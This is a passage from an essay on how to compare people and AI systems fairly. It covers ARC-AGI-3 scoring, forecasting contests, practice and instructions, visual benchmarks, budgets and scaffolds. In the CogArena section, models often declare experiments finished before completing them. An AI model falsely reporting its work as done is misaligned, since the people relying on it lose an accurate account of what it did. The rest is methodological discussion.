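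In the first human check, three people with high IQs tried the tasks, and at least one of them solved each task. This proves that people can solve the tasks, but it is weak evidence of how a typical person would do. Chollet acknowledged that a proper human study was still needed, and that nobody had shown that a good score predicts anything outside the test.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the series. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through huge numbers of possible programs. The best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules. More than 400 untrained people helped calibrate it, and they spent about five minutes on an average task, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The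 winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, while the leading companies' reasoning models made rapid progress on both versions.

The foundation believes that some of this progress came from practice. The private tasks resemble the public ones, so a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, possibly millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model received the grids as numbers. In its reasoning, it correctly called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour code. This is strong evidence that the training data included ARC tasks, but it doesn't show how much those tasks raised the score. The people in the human tests had not practised on thousands of these puzzles, so the format was no longer equally unfamiliar to people and models.

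### ARC-AGI-3 and its human testers

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. They also made the private games differ from the public ones so that practice on the public set would help less.

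The foundation tested 486 members of the public, not selected for any special skill, at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. Ten people tried each game for the first time, with a limit of 30 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten completed every level.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, which comes close to Chollet's idea of experience. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. For a model that is slower than the human baseline, the score for a level is:

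level score = (h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the median number taken by the people who completed the level (the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people completed it). If h is 10, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and a level the model doesn't complete scores zero.

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this figure describes groups of ten people, and a game can qualify even when eight of the ten fail. Suppose three people complete a five-level game and the other seven stop after the third level. The scoring rule gives each of those seven at most 40%, so even if the three who finished get 100%, the group's average is at most (3 × 100 + 7 × 40)/10, or 58%. A model that scored 60% on this game would beat the average participant, even though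 the benchmark's "human" score is 100%. Many of those who failed may also have given up early, since the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and moving on to an easier game was a sensible way to earn the bonus.

At launch, the models were far below both standards. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that both models' successors still scored below 0.5%.

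Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one of the test's two private sets when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The second condition seems closer to the human one, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. With that software, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

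ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could complete the games, and this result refutes that. By the benchmark's measure, GPT-6 Astra learns an unfamiliar game from less experience than a typical person who succeeds at it. ARC Prize does not call the model generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. What the model learned before the test also matters for claim (b). The public games had been available for months, and only OpenAI knows whether it trained the model on similar ones.

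### Do the games favour people?

Critics can object that ARC-AGI-3 assumes exactly the knowledge that people have and presents it in a form that suits their eyes. People see a moving picture, while a model receives 4,096 cells through a programming interface. Dubey and colleagues' results support the objection. Their players were helped most by knowing that distinct objects matter and that similar things behave alike, and people can still use that knowledge in games built on Core Knowledge. Dubey and colleagues also mention that people have general habits from other video games, such as expecting a goal, which avoiding known games doesn't remove.

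The foundation also selected games in a way that favours people. When too few testers completed a game, its developer watched recordings of where they got stuck and revised it, but nobody revised the games to suit models.

The foundation replies that the display and interface were not what held models back. Researchers at Duke University wrote software to help a model manage its history of moves. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, with the same kind of input, but its score on another game stayed at 0%. The first result proves that a model could take in that game's display, but one game is not enough to establish that the format never puts a model at a disadvantage. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score is better evidence because it covers a whole set of private games. It shows that any disadvantage from the display no longer prevents a model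 from beating the human baseline.

Chollet answers the complaint about assumed knowledge by arguing that a test of human-like intelligence has to use human priors, and that a system with fewer priors should count as disadvantaged. This is reasonable if the claim is about learning the kinds of things people learn, but it would not justify calling a system that fails a poor learner in general. Chollet also concedes that psychologists have not settled what people know at birth, so the list of assumed priors may be wrong.

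### Forecasting questions

Questions about the future control for prior exposure to the answer, because nobody can have seen it. For example, no training set or textbook contains the number of cars Tesla will deliver next quarter. Researchers don't have to keep such questions secret or search for leaks, as long as the humans and AI systems all answer before the event.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. It selects the bots by their results on other questions, so a lucky guess on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. The score for each question depends on the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

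bot team's score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the bots, roughly the difference between giving the correct outcome a probability of 60% and 59.8%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935), so the result is a statistical tie.

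| Round | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving a 49% probability to an outcome that the professionals gave 60%, so the bots have improved a lot in a year. The change from spring to summer 2026 is too small to be meaningful.

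The tie is between two selected teams. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far behind the professionals. AI forecasters therefore match professionals when the best bots are combined, but not in general.

Even when the answer to a forecasting question is still unknown, an AI system may be able to copy a good estimate of it. Many questions about elections or interest rates have a market price that implies a probability, and a bot can simply repeat it. This possibility led to a dispute over ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports the result given in its title. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects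 that an AI system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even if the market is overreacting. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. If a bot copies the market, its accuracy is evidence of the traders' skill rather than its own. Researchers could test for this by comparing both sides on questions that have no market.

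The human forecasts on ForecastBench also date from 2024, so the humans and AI systems did not answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professionals and bots the same questions in the same round.

Forecasting controls only for exposure to the answer. A bot may have read thousands of articles about the car industry, and it can search the latest news in seconds. In the spring round, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had the last 90 minutes, so a professional who settled on a forecast on the first day used older news than the bots did. These differences are acceptable for claim (c), but the tie is not evidence for or against claim (b), because nobody has measured how much each side had to learn to reach this level.

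An average score per question also doesn't measure how many questions each side can answer. In the spring round, Metaculus scored the bots on 297 questions, released every two hours around the clock, but the professionals answered only 99 of them. Ten professionals who take days over each question can't help a company that needs 300 forecasts by tomorrow, even if their forecasts are slightly better.

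## Giving both sides comparable instructions, practice and format

People and models can answer the same questions under different conditions. A person in an experiment usually reads an explanation and tries a few practice items, and may find out whether their answers were right. A model may receive only the test item, with no explanation of what the experimenter wants.

Giving language models a few examples of the task removed people's lead in one comparison. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested people and models on sentences with clauses inside other clauses. In "The boys that the teacher near the door calls are late", "are" has to agree with "boys", although "teacher" and "door" are closer to it. People did better than the models, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no explanation of the task. Lampinen then put a few examples at the start of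 each prompt, a rough match for the training people had received. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, report that the models now did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers of clauses than the people had faced.

The conditions can also favour the model. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), people had two practice items and then read one sentence a word at a time, with each word shown for 0.4 seconds. They had five seconds to answer a question about it. A model that receives such a sentence as text can refer back to every word while it answers. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), both sides had the same instructions, but 50 people played a graphical version of a game and the models played a text version. It would take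 a separate test to show which version is easier.

### Demands unrelated to the ability

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Developmental psychologists have long worried about such demands, because a child may fail a test by misunderstanding the question or forgetting part of it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether these demands also lower language models' scores, and whether the effect is larger for weaker models.

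Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". One method is to ask which sentence is better and have the model answer 1 or 2. The other, which BabyLM's grammar test uses, is to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The first method also requires the model to understand the question and match a sentence to a number.

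Hu and Frank compared the two methods on grammar and on predicting the last word of a passage. On two reasoning tasks, they compared writing an answer freely with choosing from a fixed set. They tested 13 base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The less demanding method usually gave better results, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. This pattern was statistically significant for three of the four tasks but not for bat-and-ball puzzles, and one family of models mostly didn't show it. They also tested one model at ten points in its training, and the less demanding method revealed its abilities earlier.

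For the tasks with right and wrong answers, they measured the gap in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. If a small model scores 80% with the easier method and 55% with the harder one, its gap is 1.39 − 0.20 = 1.19. A large model that scores 90% and 85% has a gap of 2.20 − 1.73, or about 0.46. Log odds give more weight to differences near the top of the scale, where a model makes few errors.

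Newer results suggest that the problem has faded for large models, and that prompts can even work better than probabilities. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that for the base versions of Google's Gemma 3, the gap between probabilities and prompts in the languages with the most training data fell from 0.473 at 1 billion parameters to 0.070 at 27 billion. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) covers sentences whose meaning depends on which word is stressed. Small models again did badly with prompts, but the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked to choose between two sentences than when the researchers compared probabilities. One explanation is that seeing the sentences side by side makes it clear what to judge.

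No method is always fairer, so a researcher who doubts a low score should try a second format. In BabyLM's grammar test, the models took a version with fewer demands than the people did, though adults find it easy to choose between two sentences until they get bored.

### The choice of answer options

The options in a multiple-choice test can make people and machines seem similar. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, repeated Zhou and Firestone's labelling task with ten of the meaningless-looking images and four labels for each. When the alternatives were random, people agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time. A second group saw alternatives that shared a visible feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the machine labelled a volcano, the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. This group agreed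 with the machine 28.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

People apparently used colour or shape to rule out the implausible options. The machine chose its label from 1,000, including the competing labels, so the version with random alternatives did not really put people under the same restriction as the machine.

Changing the conditions can also make a difference between people and machines disappear. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an earlier finding that the two recognise objects differently. The finding did not hold once the researchers made the conditions more equitable.

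### Four ways to look at the same picture

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough measurement of how conditions affect a human baseline. It covers visual question answering, in which a person or model answers a question about an image. The researchers took 96 questions from each of ten benchmark sets, 960 in all, and reduced each question to two possible answers. 153 people completed 35,136 trials.

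The experiment varied how long people saw the image and whether they read the question before or after it. These are the results for the 100 people who took the main test online:

| Condition | Time to view the image | Question first appears | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 0.08 seconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 0.08 seconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | As long as the person wants | After the image | 75.8% |
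| Guided search | As long as the person wants | Before the image | 81.0% |

Human baselines on the same items differed by 14 points, and by 24 points on one benchmark. Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people could take their time, but only 1.8 points when they had a glimpse too short to move their eyes to the right spot.

Kang and colleagues gave the same items to 20 models. Thirteen beat the people who had a glimpse, but only six beat the people in the guided search, so seven models were above or below "human level" depending on which group they were compared with. But Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%, above people in every condition, and six models of an older type scored 57–64%, below people in every condition.

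Guided search is the closest match for most current models, because they process the image and the question together. In free viewing, people have to remember an image before they know which detail will matter. The six older models process the image without the question, so free viewing or a glimpse is arguably the fairer comparison for them.

The two-option format raised every score. A further 33 people answered 192 of the items with the original two to five options, and accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower than on the two-option versions. Models' accuracy fell by 18 to 26 points. If people had chosen between two answers and models among four, the effect of the format could have been larger than most real differences in ability. The advantage of guided search over a glimpse was about the same in both formats.

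A small display can lower people's scores even in guided search. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people got 60.6% right, barely above guessing, although the benchmark's published human score is 98.95%. The comparison is approximate because the published score covers the full benchmark in its original format. Still, people probably scored lower because the images were at most 6.7 inches wide and they could not zoom in. A model that beats 60.6% on these items may have better access to the image rather than better vision.

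Benchmark papers rarely give readers enough detail to spot such a problem. Kang and colleagues checked the 101 papers behind a widely used collection of visual benchmarks. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Nobody can repeat the other human studies from their published descriptions, though they may have been done carefully.

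Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard condition, with the same items, answer options and scoring for both sides. When small details matter, people should be able to zoom in or see the full resolution, or else the report should state that the display limited their score. The report should also give the following:

- how long people saw each image, and whether the question came first
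- the size and resolution of the image and the viewing distance
- the answer format
- the number of people who answered each item and how far they agreed

The researchers asked 12 models to answer as someone would after a brief glimpse or a longer look. The models' accuracy changed by at most 3 points across the conditions, against 14 for people, so prompting models this way doesn't replace testing people under each condition.

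### How people respond to bad instructions

Some comparisons assume what people would do instead of measuring it. In 2022 Webson and Pavlick found that models did about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones, which seemed to show that models don't use instructions as people do. Webson, Loo and colleagues then gave such instructions to people in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023).

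The underlying task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. A proper instruction was something like "Are we justified in saying that...?" An irrelevant one was a remark about city planning or soup stock, placed between the passage and the statement. A misleading instruction set a different task, such as deciding whether the passage was sports news. For misleading instructions, the researchers picked examples where the two tasks had opposite answers, so a "yes" or "no" showed which task the person had done.

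The researchers collected 597 responses from crowdworkers and excluded 93 people who answered suspiciously fast. Each person's first question was the test question, without practice or feedback. People mostly ignored the irrelevant remarks and worked out the task. With one such remark, about Middle English, people got 79% right and the four models got between 67% and 83%. With misleading instructions, people did what the instruction asked. Most of the models tended to keep judging whether the statement followed, although GPT-4 was closer to people.

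People therefore showed half of the supposedly inhuman behaviour too, but the rest was a real difference, at least for models of that time. Developers have since trained models much more heavily to follow instructions, so the result is mainly a warning against guessing how people would behave.

In a small pilot, each student answered 32 questions under one instruction. Some were told after each answer whether it was right, which always depended on whether the statement followed from the passage. Students told to look for a paraphrase soon noticed that answers weren't being marked that way, and they switched tasks. Those given the same instruction without feedback kept looking for paraphrases. Only eight students received feedback, but the pilot illustrates that a person with feedback and a model with only the instruction may be trying to do different things.

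Participants may also have practice from earlier studies. In another pilot, Webson and colleagues compared 29 crowdworkers who reported never having taken part in language studies with 67 unscreened workers. The newcomers followed instructions more closely. They did better with proper instructions and were much more likely to be misled by misleading ones. The researchers called the results inconclusive and did not exclude experienced workers from the main study. The two groups also came from separate pilots, so they may have differed in other ways.

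### Testing both sides with and without practice

Researchers can measure the effect of preparation by randomly assigning people to two groups. One group gets an explanation, practice items and feedback before the test, and the other goes straight to the test. The researchers also run the model twice, once with a bare prompt and once with the same preparation that the first group got. Both groups and both runs of the model use the same test. Each group needs different people because nobody can unlearn the practice, whereas the same model can start each run afresh.

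The important number is the difference between the two gains:

difference = (model with practice − model without) − (people with practice − people without)

These invented results show how to read the main patterns:

| Pattern | People without → with practice | Model without → with practice | Difference in gains | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model gains | 80% → 81% | 60% → 82% | 21 points | The bare prompt hid what the model can do |
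| Only people gain | 60% → 80% | 75% → 76% | −19 points | People had not understood the task, and the model's lead came from that |
| Both gain equally | 60% → 75% | 70% → 85% | 0 points | The model leads by 10 points whenever preparation is equal |
| Neither gains | 80% → 81% | 60% → 61% | 0 points | Lack of practice does not explain the gap, unless the practice was useless |

The third pattern is the easiest to miss. If a study compares practised people with an unpractised model, people win 75% to 70%, although the model is 10 points ahead in both fair comparisons. If it compares unpractised people with a practised model, the model wins by 25 points.

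Practice can raise a score by teaching the test-taker what the task is or by improving the ability being tested. To separate these effects, researchers can add a condition in which the practice items have the same format but different content. For a two-choice grammar test, these might be sums with two possible answers. Suppose a model scores 60% without practice, 79% after practising on sums and 82% after practising on grammar. Most of its gain then came from getting used to the format, and only the last 3 points could reflect learning about grammar.

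A model that starts near 100% has little room to gain, so a small gain there doesn't show that practice was useless.

### Software that gives both sides the same trial

Researchers often change a human experiment when they turn it into a prompt. They may shorten the instructions, drop the practice items or replace a slider with a number. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *COGGYM* by writing each experiment only once, in a single file that contains the instructions, items and answer options. The software uses this file to build both a web page for people and a prompt for models. The first release covers 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly about everyday reasoning. An AI agent drafts each file, and a researcher compares the result with the original experiment.

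To check the conversion, the researchers recruited 521 people for 15 of the experiments. They measured agreement with the original participants by R², the squared correlation between average answers, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The new participants reached 0.84 and the model Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62. The web pages preserved most of the original human results, so noise in the human data is unlikely to explain the model's lower figure. The check validates the web pages better than the prompts, because a model could still struggle with the format of a faithful prompt. The software also repeats the instructions in the prompt for every trial, whereas a person reads them once and can learn from one trial to the next. R² measures how closely a model's answers match people's, not how good those answers are.

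*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has models take ten experiments in a web browser, with the instruction screens and practice trials that a person would see. This comes closer to the human situation but adds the demand of operating a web page. Of 400 sessions, 233 failed at least one completion check, and in 191 of those the model had declared the experiment finished too early. In one experiment, participants judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, but the software sent the models screenshots, and a single screenshot contains no motion.

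The human side of CogArena is weaker because no person has taken its versions of the experiments. Fernandez and colleagues calculated the human baseline for 24 of its 31 performance measures from data released by the original studies. The original experiments may differ from CogArena's versions in their images, length or layout. Their participants also faced the usual response deadlines, which Fernandez and colleagues switched off for the models.

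Such differences can reverse a result. CogArena scores a model's performance as Φ((x − μ)/σ), where x is the model's result, μ and σ are the human mean and standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. A score of 0.5 means that the model matches the average person. Suppose the original participants averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 10, and a model gets 75%. Its score is Φ(−0.5), or 0.31. If the new version is harder and people would average 70% on it with the same standard deviation, the correct score is Φ(0.5), or 0.69. Using the original participants' results would therefore rate an above-average model as below average.

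Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge the problem, make no claim about how models compare with people on CogArena itself, and plan to collect human data next. Until then, borrowed human data can show whether a model shares people's broad tendencies, such as remembering the start of a list best, but not whether the model or people perform better when their scores are close.

### The same conditions or the best conditions

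Researchers disagree about whether to give both sides the same conditions or to give each the conditions in which it performs best. Millière and Rathkopf warn of anthropocentric bias, which means judging models by human standards without a good reason, so the same conditions may be less fair than they sound.

One form of this bias is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. Researchers often point out that a model can pass without the ability, but they are slower to consider that it can fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it lowers the score but is conceptually separate from the ability in question. They want people and models to face similar auxiliary demands. This may require testing them under different conditions, because a step that is trivial for a person may be hard for a model.

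The second part of that test can be hard to apply. In a dispute from 2023 and 2024, models solved letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" (the answer is MNQ). Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which those models did badly without tools. People can look back at the alphabet. But applying a rule to unfamiliar material is also part of analogy, so the low score alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A researcher could print a number beside each letter for both people and models, and if the models then caught up, that would show that counting was the obstacle.

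The other form of bias is dismissing a success because the model reached it differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can add if it has a general method for addition, even one that no person uses, but not if it looks up memorised sums. By the same reasoning, a good score still has value even if the model needed a prompt that would look strange to a person.

A team that seeks the best conditions for each side may put more effort into one than the other. For example, it might try 50 prompts on the model but write the human instructions in an afternoon. If it picks the prompt that scores highest on the test itself, part of that score is luck. The team should choose prompts using separate items, pilot the human instructions, and rewrite whatever confuses people.

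For claim (a), that the system has the ability, researchers should test each side under the conditions that suit it best, provided that the items and marking stay the same and the help doesn't supply the answer. A failure under those conditions is real evidence that the ability is missing.

Testing claim (b), about learning efficiency, requires giving both sides the same explanation, examples and feedback, because the amount of help is part of what the researcher wants to measure. The format may differ if the information is the same. For example, a person can see a coloured grid where a model gets a table of numbers.

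For claim (c), that the system can do the work, both sides should have the preparation they would get on the job. A firm that trains new clerks for a week and plans to give its model two pages of instructions should do the same in the trial. If specialists spend three months perfecting the prompt, the results predict how the model will perform at a firm that employs such specialists.

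## Setting time, tools, attempts and cost

Every comparison sets a budget, meaning the time, money, computing power or number of attempts allowed on a task. The winner can depend on which of these the researchers hold equal, so giving both sides the same budget is not necessarily fair. Researchers can also easily leave work out of the budget, such as three months a specialist spent on a prompt.

In an invented example, a person and a model each try to make a program run faster by thinking of changes and testing them on GPUs, the chips that run most AI software. The person earns $100 an hour and tests one idea every two hours. Each idea uses 6 GPU-hours and cuts the running time by 2 percentage points. To keep the sums simple, the person's GPUs are free. The model tests an idea every ten minutes, and each idea costs $80 and uses 1 GPU-hour. The model finds the easy improvements first, so its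 total cut in running time is 3% after 4 ideas, 6% after 10, 9% after 24 and 10% after 48, and never exceeds 11%.

| What both sides get | Person | Model | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ideas to test | 8% | 3% | Person |
| $800 | 8% | 6% | Person |
| 24 GPU-hours | 8% | 9% | Model |
| 8 hours on the clock | 8% | 10% | Model |

Which row to use depends on which resource is scarce. A firm deciding whom to pay should compare results for the same money, and a laboratory with too few GPUs should compare them for the same GPU-hours. Clock time matters most when there is a deadline. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed on every test, but note that it partly reflects hardware and network connections rather than thinking. For claim (b), about learning efficiency, the closest measure is the number of ideas tested, which is similar to the count of moves in ARC-AGI-3.

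The size of the budget matters as much as the unit. After 16 hours, the person has cut the running time by 16% and the model has cut it by no more than 11%, so the person is now ahead when the budget is measured in clock time too.

### Plotting score against budget

Whether humans or AI systems score higher can depend on the budget they are given. The best-known historical case is RE-Bench (2024), which gave human experts and AI agents (systems that work through many steps on their own) the same AI research tasks. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports that the agents did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones. PaperBench (2025) had the same pattern. A test at only one budget could have shown either side clearly ahead, but a graph of each side's score against its budget would show the reversal.

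METR proposes summarising such a graph by the point where the curves cross, which it calls the expenditure horizon. Below that amount of money, the agent achieves more than a person would for the same price, and above it the person achieves more. Even if an agent beats a person at $1,000, running it twice may not beat a person at $2,000. METR explains that the agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, in which case a second run would mostly find the same ones again.

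As a trial, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to cut the training time by 1%. Six AI models then each tried to improve on the March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Two made no real progress, and the other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, beat the record by about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 of work would have cut the time by about 4%.

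The trial also showed that a graph of the best score so far can rise through luck alone, because some runs happen to be faster than others. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to improve the record, but the gains disappeared when METR ran their programs again.

The crossing point is also very sensitive to the human estimate. If people need only $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. A tenfold change in the human cost moves the horizon by a factor of 120. Publishing both curves with their uncertainty is safer than publishing the crossing point alone.

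Cost figures for humans and AI systems should also include the same things. METR counted the agents' GPU time, which made up most of their cost, but left out the human contributors' GPU time. This probably made little difference here, because the two contributors spent $6,000 to $8,000 on GPUs over 25 records, or about $300 a record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of work.

People plan around the time they expect to have, which complicates their score-over-time curves. Someone given eight hours may spend the first hour reading, so their score after one hour understates what they would have achieved with a one-hour limit. If performance under the shorter time limit matters, a separate group should work under that limit.

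### How TasteVal compares researchers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a good example of how to design such a comparison. It tests how well people and AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, using eight unpublished tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model.

The person or model under test describes an experiment but writes no code. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 carries out the experiment and reports back, without being told whether it is working for a person or a model. Because everyone uses the same agent, differences in programming skill have little effect on the result. To check that this arrangement did not hold models back, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 both design and carry out the experiments itself, and it performed about equally well.

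Each side had 40 hours of use on a single GPU, within a limit of 120 hours of elapsed time. GPU hours counted only while the chip was working, so time spent thinking did not use them up. No person and only 1.3% of the model runs reached the 120-hour limit.

The human participants were 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject and writing a short review before seeing the full task. This preparation partly makes up for the model's exposure to a much wider range of text. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

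The main result is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs / GPU-hours the model needs

The multiplier is the time the expert takes to reach a score divided by the time the model takes to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. The two rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. If the model finishes with the lower score after 40 hours and the expert passed that score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x.

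Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3x, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because the multipliers often differed greatly between tasks, so a different set of tasks could have given quite a different average. The whole interval is still above 1, which is good evidence that Opus 5.5 used its experiments more efficiently than the best experts on tasks like these. The comparison also favored the humans, because it used the best human attempt at each task but the average of the model's six attempts.

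The multiplier makes the lead sound larger than the final results do. Opus 5.5's improvement over a weak starting solution was only 14% larger than the experts'. When progress slows towards the end of a budget, a small lead in score can correspond to many hours of work.

The 2.3x figure is also partly indirect. Once a model has passed the expert's best score, a direct comparison shows only how quickly the model reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measured the newest models against an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and converted the result using models they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. If a new model were 1.8 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, the new model's multiplier would be 1.8 × 1.3, or about 2.3.

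An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the coding agent and the GPU, while an expert's run cost $9,123, about 30 times as much. Jaffe and Sherburn plot individual curves against spending for four tasks. On these tasks, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the best person for less money. The curves did not cross within the budgets tested, so the reversal seen in RE-Bench did not occur.

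Equal GPU-hours did not limit how much the models could reason between experiments. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the medium setting and 1.29 at the highest. The intervals around the last two include 1, but the trend is clear enough that any report of such a result should state the reasoning setting.

Jaffe and Sherburn list reasons why the results may overstate the models' ability. The tasks need only one GPU and have a clear score that is quick to calculate, while real research often has neither advantage. The test also leaves out choosing which problem to work on. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The experts never attempted that version, so the lower figure comes from comparing a model working without a score to people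 who had one.

Jaffe and Sherburn also made little effort to find the best prompts and software for the models, which may have held them back. A model with $9,123 to spend might have done much better.

The experts may also have been at a disadvantage. An automatic check rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague, and the best expert runs averaged 5.6 rejections, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Across all the human runs, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU-hours than in the first ten, so people were apparently still learning how to write for the coding agent. Rejections used no GPU time, but a practice task might have helped the experts avoid some of them.

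### Whether the scaffold counts as part of the model

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems, and they compare a system's parts to the parts of a brain. The analogy is imperfect because a developer can put the same model into a different scaffold in an afternoon, and no one can swap the parts of a person's brain that way.

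The scaffold can make a large difference to a model's score. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models build AI agents for businesses. GPT-5.5 scored at most 11.9% in the researchers' own scaffold and 33.3% in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 5 scored at most 55.7% in the researchers' scaffold and 59.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

A larger budget may explain part of the gain. The companies' scaffolds did not apply the researchers' limits, and Claude Code used about two to three times as much text per attempt when the instructions included a round of self-improvement. Without that round, Opus 5 used about the same amount of text in both scaffolds, and Claude Code's score was slightly lower, at 51.7%.

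A scaffold can also change the cost of a result more than the result itself. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested AI systems on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. Each system started with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before naming a disease. OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% right and ordered an average of $7,850 worth of tests and visits per patient. With a scaffold that had it play five doctors with different roles, including one who objected to wasteful tests, it got 79.9% right at about $2,400 per patient.

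For claim (c), that the system can do the work, the test should include the scaffold, because an employer would use it too. A claim about the model alone needs results from several scaffolds, or at least the name of the one used. "GPT-5.5 scores 33%" is incomplete without the scaffold, just as a human score is incomplete if it doesn't mention that the participants used computers.

### Which tools people may use

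People have their own equivalents of a scaffold, such as reference books, search engines and colleagues. Nori and colleagues took most of these away. They told 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, not to use search engines, AI models or other online medical sources. The physicians got 19.9% of the cases right, at an average cost of $2,963 in tests and visits. The best got 41%.

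The rule was reasonable because the cases and their answers are online, where a physician could have found them with a quick search, and many search engines now include AI-written answers. But the rule also removed the medical guidelines that physicians consult at work, while the model could use everything it had retained from training. An offline library of textbooks and guidelines that predate the cases would have given physicians their usual references without the published answers.

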